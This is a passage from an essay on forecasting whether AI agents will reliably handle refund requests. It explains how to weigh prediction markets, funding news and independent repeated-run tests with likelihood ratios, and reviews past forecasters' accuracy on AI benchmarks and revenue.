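The last contract bears most directly on whether agents are becoming steadier, but it has almost no traders. Its description also gives the ratio for Opus 4.6 as "nearly 12:1", but the correct figure is about 10:1.

Traders gave the three-hour contract an 86% chance in April 2026. Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos Hits 3 Hour METR Horizon* reports that Claude Mythos reached a horizon of three hours and six minutes the next month. The traders favored the correct outcome, but a single success can't show whether 86% was a better estimate than 60%.

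Small markets are also easy to distort. A startup that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars could use very little money to move the price of a contract with $1,300 behind it, then quote that price in an advertisement. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, but probably not by enough to pay for their own tests of the agent. Asterisk found that more heavily traded markets were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but not if they were shorter. The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has some reason to judge prediction markets harshly.

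Traders also have to predict what the tester will do. One Manifold trader cited METR's original estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR later corrected to 12. Both figures fell within the contract's range of eight to 16 hours, but the correction would have reversed the result if the threshold had been 13 hours. The tester may also never publish a score. METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its tasks had nearly become too easy for agents, and a trader on the three-hour contract thought METR might stop reporting the figure.

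A contract on the refund forecast would therefore have to name the tester and the test version, set the date on which a published score counts, and specify what happens if no score appears. It would also need real money, which a large buyer of customer service agents could provide by offering to trade at a small expected loss. The buyer would in effect be paying other traders to find out whether the agents work.

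## How far a market signal should move a forecast

Until somebody sets up a contract on the refund forecast, forecasters have to combine the evidence themselves. They can do this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. With R for the result, M for the published measurements and S for the signal, as before,

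likelihood ratio = P(S | R, M) / P(S | not R, M).

News with a ratio of 1 should not change the forecast, however exciting the news is. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### The procedure

1. Name the result, the tester and the date. The refund forecast requires an independent tester to report a pass^5 of at least 95% by the end of 2027, under the conditions set earlier.
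2. Start from the measured trend. Extend the latest results to the deadline, then allow for any conditions the trend doesn't cover.
3. List the signals that have appeared since the last measurement, with their dates and sources.
4. Group the signals that repeat the same information, and count each group once.
5. Give each group a likelihood ratio. Write down the chance of seeing the signal if the result is going to happen and the chance if it isn't, then divide.
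6. Convert the starting probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply by the ratios, and convert back.
7. Record the forecast, the ratios and the reasons, so that someone can score them later.

In the second step, the growth rate is a better guide than any one model's time horizon, because ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times barely affect the growth rate. In the earlier calculation, agents' average success reaches 95% during 2027, and pass^5 reaches 95% later. A starting forecast of 30% is therefore plausible, but it and the ratios below are illustrations.

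### A worked example

A startup that sells refund agents announces a funding round. The forecaster thinks such a round had a 30% chance of happening this quarter if the refund forecast will come true, and a 20% chance if it won't. The ratio is 30/20, or 1.5.

Odds before: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

Odds after: 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64

New forecast: 0.64 / 1.64 = 39%

Suppose that instead of a funding round, an independent tester runs a current agent five times on each of 100 refund requests and reports that it handled 90% of them correctly all five times (a pass^5 of 90%). The forecaster thinks this had a 40% chance of happening by now if the forecast will come true and a 5% chance if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 8.

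| Evidence, starting from 30% | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The funding round | 1.5 | 39% |
| Three reports of the round, wrongly treated as independent | 1.5³ = 3.4 | 59% |
| The independent repeated-run test | 8 | 77% |

About five independent funding rounds would move the forecast as far as the one test. The rough size of a round's likelihood ratio matters more than its exact value, since any ratio from 1.1 to 2 gives a forecast between 32% and 46%.

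If a funding round raises the forecast, a quarter without one has to lower it. In this example, a quiet quarter has a 70% chance if the forecast is going to come true and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.875, which lowers a 30% forecast to 27%. One round and three quiet quarters multiply to 1.5 × 0.875³, or almost exactly 1, so the forecast ends the year where it began. Someone who updates on every announcement but ignores quiet quarters will grow more confident each year, even when the evidence as a whole gives no reason to.

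### Counting the same news once

Journalists would report the round whether or not the agents are going to pass the test. Once a forecaster knows about the round, an article about it therefore has a ratio of 1. In general, the ratio for a second signal has to assume that the first has already happened:

combined ratio = (ratio for A) × (ratio for B, given A).

Suppose a rival raises money a week later. Investors often follow each other, so the forecaster might give the rival's round a 55% chance if the refund forecast is going to come true and a 50% chance if it isn't. That is a ratio of 1.1, and the two rounds together raise the forecast to 41%. Giving the rival's round the same 1.5 ratio as the first would raise it to 49%.

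Signals that look different can also repeat the same information. A better model's release, higher test scores, a startup's launch, its rising revenue and its next funding round can all have one main cause. A forecaster who started from the trend already expected a better model at about that time, so the only new evidence is how far the model beat the trend or fell short of it.

The same applies when a funding round follows a good test. Multiplying the test's factor of 8 by the round's 1.5 would take the forecast to 84%. But if the investors bought in because they had read the test results, the round adds no new evidence and the forecast should stay at 77%.

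### Which signals deserve the most weight

The table gives rough ratios for good news about the refund forecast. They are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and nobody has measured them.

| Signal | Likely ratio | Reason | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repeated-run test | 4 to 10 | It measures nearly the same thing as the forecast | It uses hundreds of real customer messages | The test is small or has faulty answers |
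| Renewal for unattended use, with a published error rate | 2 to 5 | The customer pays for the mistakes | An outsider audited the errors | The shop rarely looks for wrong refunds |
| Seller's own repeated-run score | 1.3 to 2.5 | The measure is right, but the seller chose to publish it | The seller describes the tasks, attempts and human help | Only the best result appears |
| New model that beats the trend | 1.2 to 2 | Startups can switch to it quickly | It improves pass^k | It improves only average scores |
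| Funding round | 1.1 to 1.5 | Investors may have seen error logs | Existing investors with access to the logs buy more | The market is hot |
| Renewals for assisted use | 1.1 to 1.4 | The agent is worth having with a check | Customers are checking less and finding few errors | Customers still check everything |
| Revenue growth | 1 to 1.3 | Somebody finds the agent useful | Customers pay only for correct results | New customers hide departures |
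| Higher valuation or share price | 1 to 1.1 | Interest rates and competition also move prices | The price moved on news about errors | Similar companies rose as much |
| Launch or demonstration | 1 to 1.1 | An unreliable agent can succeed once | Outsiders can try it at once | There is only a waitlist |

The 1.5 in the worked example is at the top of the range for a funding round, so it suits a round in which well-informed insiders increased their stakes. For an ordinary round in a hot market, a value closer to 1.1 is more appropriate.

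A seller's own score is weaker evidence than an independent test, mostly because a seller is more likely to report a high score when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the pass^5 of 90% came from a company's announcement instead. The chance of seeing it is still 40% if the forecast is going to come true. If it isn't, there is a 5% chance that the company earned the score honestly, and perhaps another 20% that it picked easy requests or had staff help the agent. The ratio falls from 40/5 to 40/25, or 1.6, and the forecast rises only to 41%. Good answers to the seven questions applied to Devin would justify a higher ratio, because they would reduce the extra 20%.

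The price of a prediction contract doesn't belong in the table because it is already a probability. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 30% and sees a contract on it trading at 50 cents should move to perhaps 40% if many informed people are trading, but should hardly move if only four are.

### Capability, reliability, adoption and revenue

The ratios also depend on what the forecast is about. A forecast about refund agents might concern capability (an agent gets 95% of requests right on a single attempt), reliability (the refund forecast), adoption (a quarter of large US shops let an agent pay refunds without review) or revenue (sales of such agents double in a year).

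| Good news | Capability | Reliability | Adoption | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repeated-run test | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Higher average benchmark score | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Large funding round | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Several big retailers sign contracts | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Models become much cheaper to run | Almost none | Weak | Moderate | Unclear |

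A funding round helps adoption and revenue directly, because it pays for salespeople and discounts. Cheaper models could help reliability a little, since companies could afford to have an agent check its own work more often. They could raise or lower revenue, depending on whether new customers make up for lower prices.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted both the revenue of leading AI companies and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up developers' work. According to a tally by the *AI 2027* team, cited in a discussion on Second Thoughts, revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level and uplift only 17%. A forecaster who judged uplift by revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

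AI capability can also grow faster than revenue. The two-year scorecard *Situational Awareness* found that benchmark scores had met the predictions of the 2024 essay of the same name, but revenue had fallen short of the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had run-rate revenue of about $45 billion in spring 2026, and even the most generous estimate of AI revenue was about $60 billion. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked five groups, including economists and AI company employees, about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual economic growth of only 2.5%.

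### When sentiment falls

Pessimism about AI is no better as evidence than optimism. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a lot of discussion at the end of 2024 about whether AI progress was "hitting a wall". Over the next year, the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. In January 2026, Fortune's *Crystal ball* printed a reader's prediction that "the AI hype cycle will pop" that year. US investors then put more money into AI companies in six months than in the whole of 2025. The same reader predicted that companies would pay only for AI that did real work, which could be true even in a boom.

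Suppose the valuations of agent startups halve, and the forecaster thinks this had a 20% chance of happening if the refund forecast is going to come true and a 25% chance if it isn't. The ratio is then 0.8, and the forecast drops from 30% to 26%. If higher interest rates caused the whole fall in valuations, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 30%. Counting three articles about the fall as independent evidence would lower the forecast to 18%, which is the same mistake as before in the other direction. Pessimists, such as short sellers and consultants, can also have motives for what they say.

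Some bad news should lower a forecast a lot. For example, if a large shop had stopped checking its agent's refunds and then resumed checking them because of an audit, a likelihood ratio of 0.3 would be reasonable, and the forecast would fall to 11%.

Disappointment is hardest to interpret when progress is fast but slower than people had hoped. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two. Greenblatt concluded that progress had not been that fast, but also that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. A forecaster who had expected the long-run trend to continue should therefore have predicted faster progress after this news, even though it disappointed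 people who had hoped for more.

### How forecasters have done

Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest ran a public survey asking people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 forecasters with the outcomes. Some forecasters also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

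| What they predicted | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
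| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the expected share. On revenue, only 58% did, and the median forecast was too low by nearly half, even though half of the forecasters expected machines that could beat people at every task by 2030. On Planned Obsolescence, the blog where she publishes her forecasts, Cotra similarly reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, though she still came third.

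An outdated starting figure explains about half of the revenue error. The survey started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

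The survey also shows how a company's claim can move a forecast. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, claiming a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters overreacted slightly, but the claim made them more accurate. It was an unusually good claim because it gave a score on a named test. Even so, the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%.

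The outcomes of AI Digest's 2026 survey will be known only after the year ends. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* is a play-money market on one of the survey's questions, and its traders put a 53% chance on a doubling time below four months. METR's November update put the doubling time at 3.6 months. But the update also added new tasks, and the market's rules accept a new task set only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, so people could still dispute how the market should resolve.

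Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how one result can move an expert too far. In January, she forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6's strong result in February, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. By November, METR's figure was about 40 hours, between the two guesses, though the new tasks make the comparison rough and the year isn't quite over.

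The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to make and judge forecasts. It runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The table draws on FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| What they predicted | When | Median forecast | Known so far |
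|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | April and May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | November and December 2025 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Top AI companies' valuation per employee at the end of 2030, from $14.2 million | November and December 2025 | Experts $20 million | Not yet due |

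Agents almost reached the experts' forecast for the whole year before the survey had closed. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It would have reached 5.8 hours by the end of December if it had doubled every 131 days, the doubling time METR had estimated for the 50% horizon. The panel evidently expected progress to slow, but it did not slow in the first three weeks.

The programming result is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. A reader commented on FRI's post that the score came from 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could have been from 15% to 58%. A question about the best reported score will also tend to resolve high, because the best score can reflect luck as well as a good model.

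Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in older contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two, run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, where this happened in 2021 and again in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. But forecasters in the same tournament were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

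Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend. This is the best reason to start with the trend and adjust it only slightly for signals. The median's better accuracy is also a reason to have several people choose the likelihood ratios separately and use the median.

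Forecasters have recently been too cautious about capability and revenue, but that doesn't justify raising a pass^5 forecast by a similar amount, because none of the outcomes in these tables is a repeated-run score.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score grades a forecast as (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the result happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If no agent passes the refund test by the deadline, a forecast of 39% scores 0.15 and one of 59% scores 0.35. If the right probability was 39%, counting the round three times worsens the average score by (0.59 − 0.39)² = 0.04. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards people for stating what they really believe. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to show that their time horizon estimates predicted agents' successes better.

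A single score is mostly luck, but a forecaster can use a record of many forecasts to test the ratios. Suppose a forecaster has 40 resolved forecasts about agents. Twelve came true, and a large funding round had preceded six of them. Of the 28 that failed, a round had preceded 12. The ratio is (6/12) / (12/28), or about 1.2, so 1.5 was probably too high. Chance could still have a large effect on an estimate from 40 cases, but the estimate is better than a guess.

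### The case for trusting markets more

The best argument for giving markets more weight is that they may reflect information the public doesn't have. METR's staff had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the staff found most informative. Employees, and perhaps some investors, can act on such evidence long before anyone publishes it.

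Public tests also go out of date. When METR updated its list of time horizons in May 2026, it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged that hard tasks were running short. Revenue can keep rising after a test runs out of hard tasks, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites the rapid growth of coding agents' popularity and revenue alongside METR's results. Anyone who had taken investors' enthusiasm seriously in late 2024 might also have predicted AI revenue better than AI Digest's forecasters did.

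These are good reasons to use market signals to forecast revenue, and sometimes capability, but much weaker reasons to use them to forecast reliability. Private evidence can be hard to interpret even for people who have seen it. METR found that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Most investors see less than METR did. The assessment was also about the speed of AI research, and an investor who knew that speed exactly still might not know how often an agent pays the wrong refund.

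Insiders' estimates also vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates a twofold speedup in coding from AI. The evidence it considers includes a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged fourfold, a private estimate of 1.7-fold for AI research work in general, and METR's trial, which suggested 1.04- to 1.2-fold but probably understated the effect. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

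A test that has become too easy is less of a problem for measuring reliability than for measuring capability. Testers need tasks that an agent fails in order to find out how long a task it can manage. But checking whether it handles refunds dependably takes many ordinary refund requests and repeated runs. If the agent passes nearly all of them, testers can add more of the same kind without inventing harder ones.

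A forecaster can also update an old test result without using a valuation. Suppose an agent failed 20% of refund requests in a test six months ago. If time horizons double every 131 days and each doubling cuts the odds of failure by about a third, its successor should now fail about 12%. This is at least an estimate of the failure rate itself, but it is uncertain, so the forecaster should allow a wider range than for a fresh test.

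Market signals deserve more weight when no one has tested agents recently and investors have seen detailed error records. If existing investors in a startup whose agents handle refunds read its audited logs and then doubled their stakes, a likelihood ratio of 2 would be reasonable, and the forecast would rise from 30% to 46%. The startup could move the forecast much further by publishing the logs.
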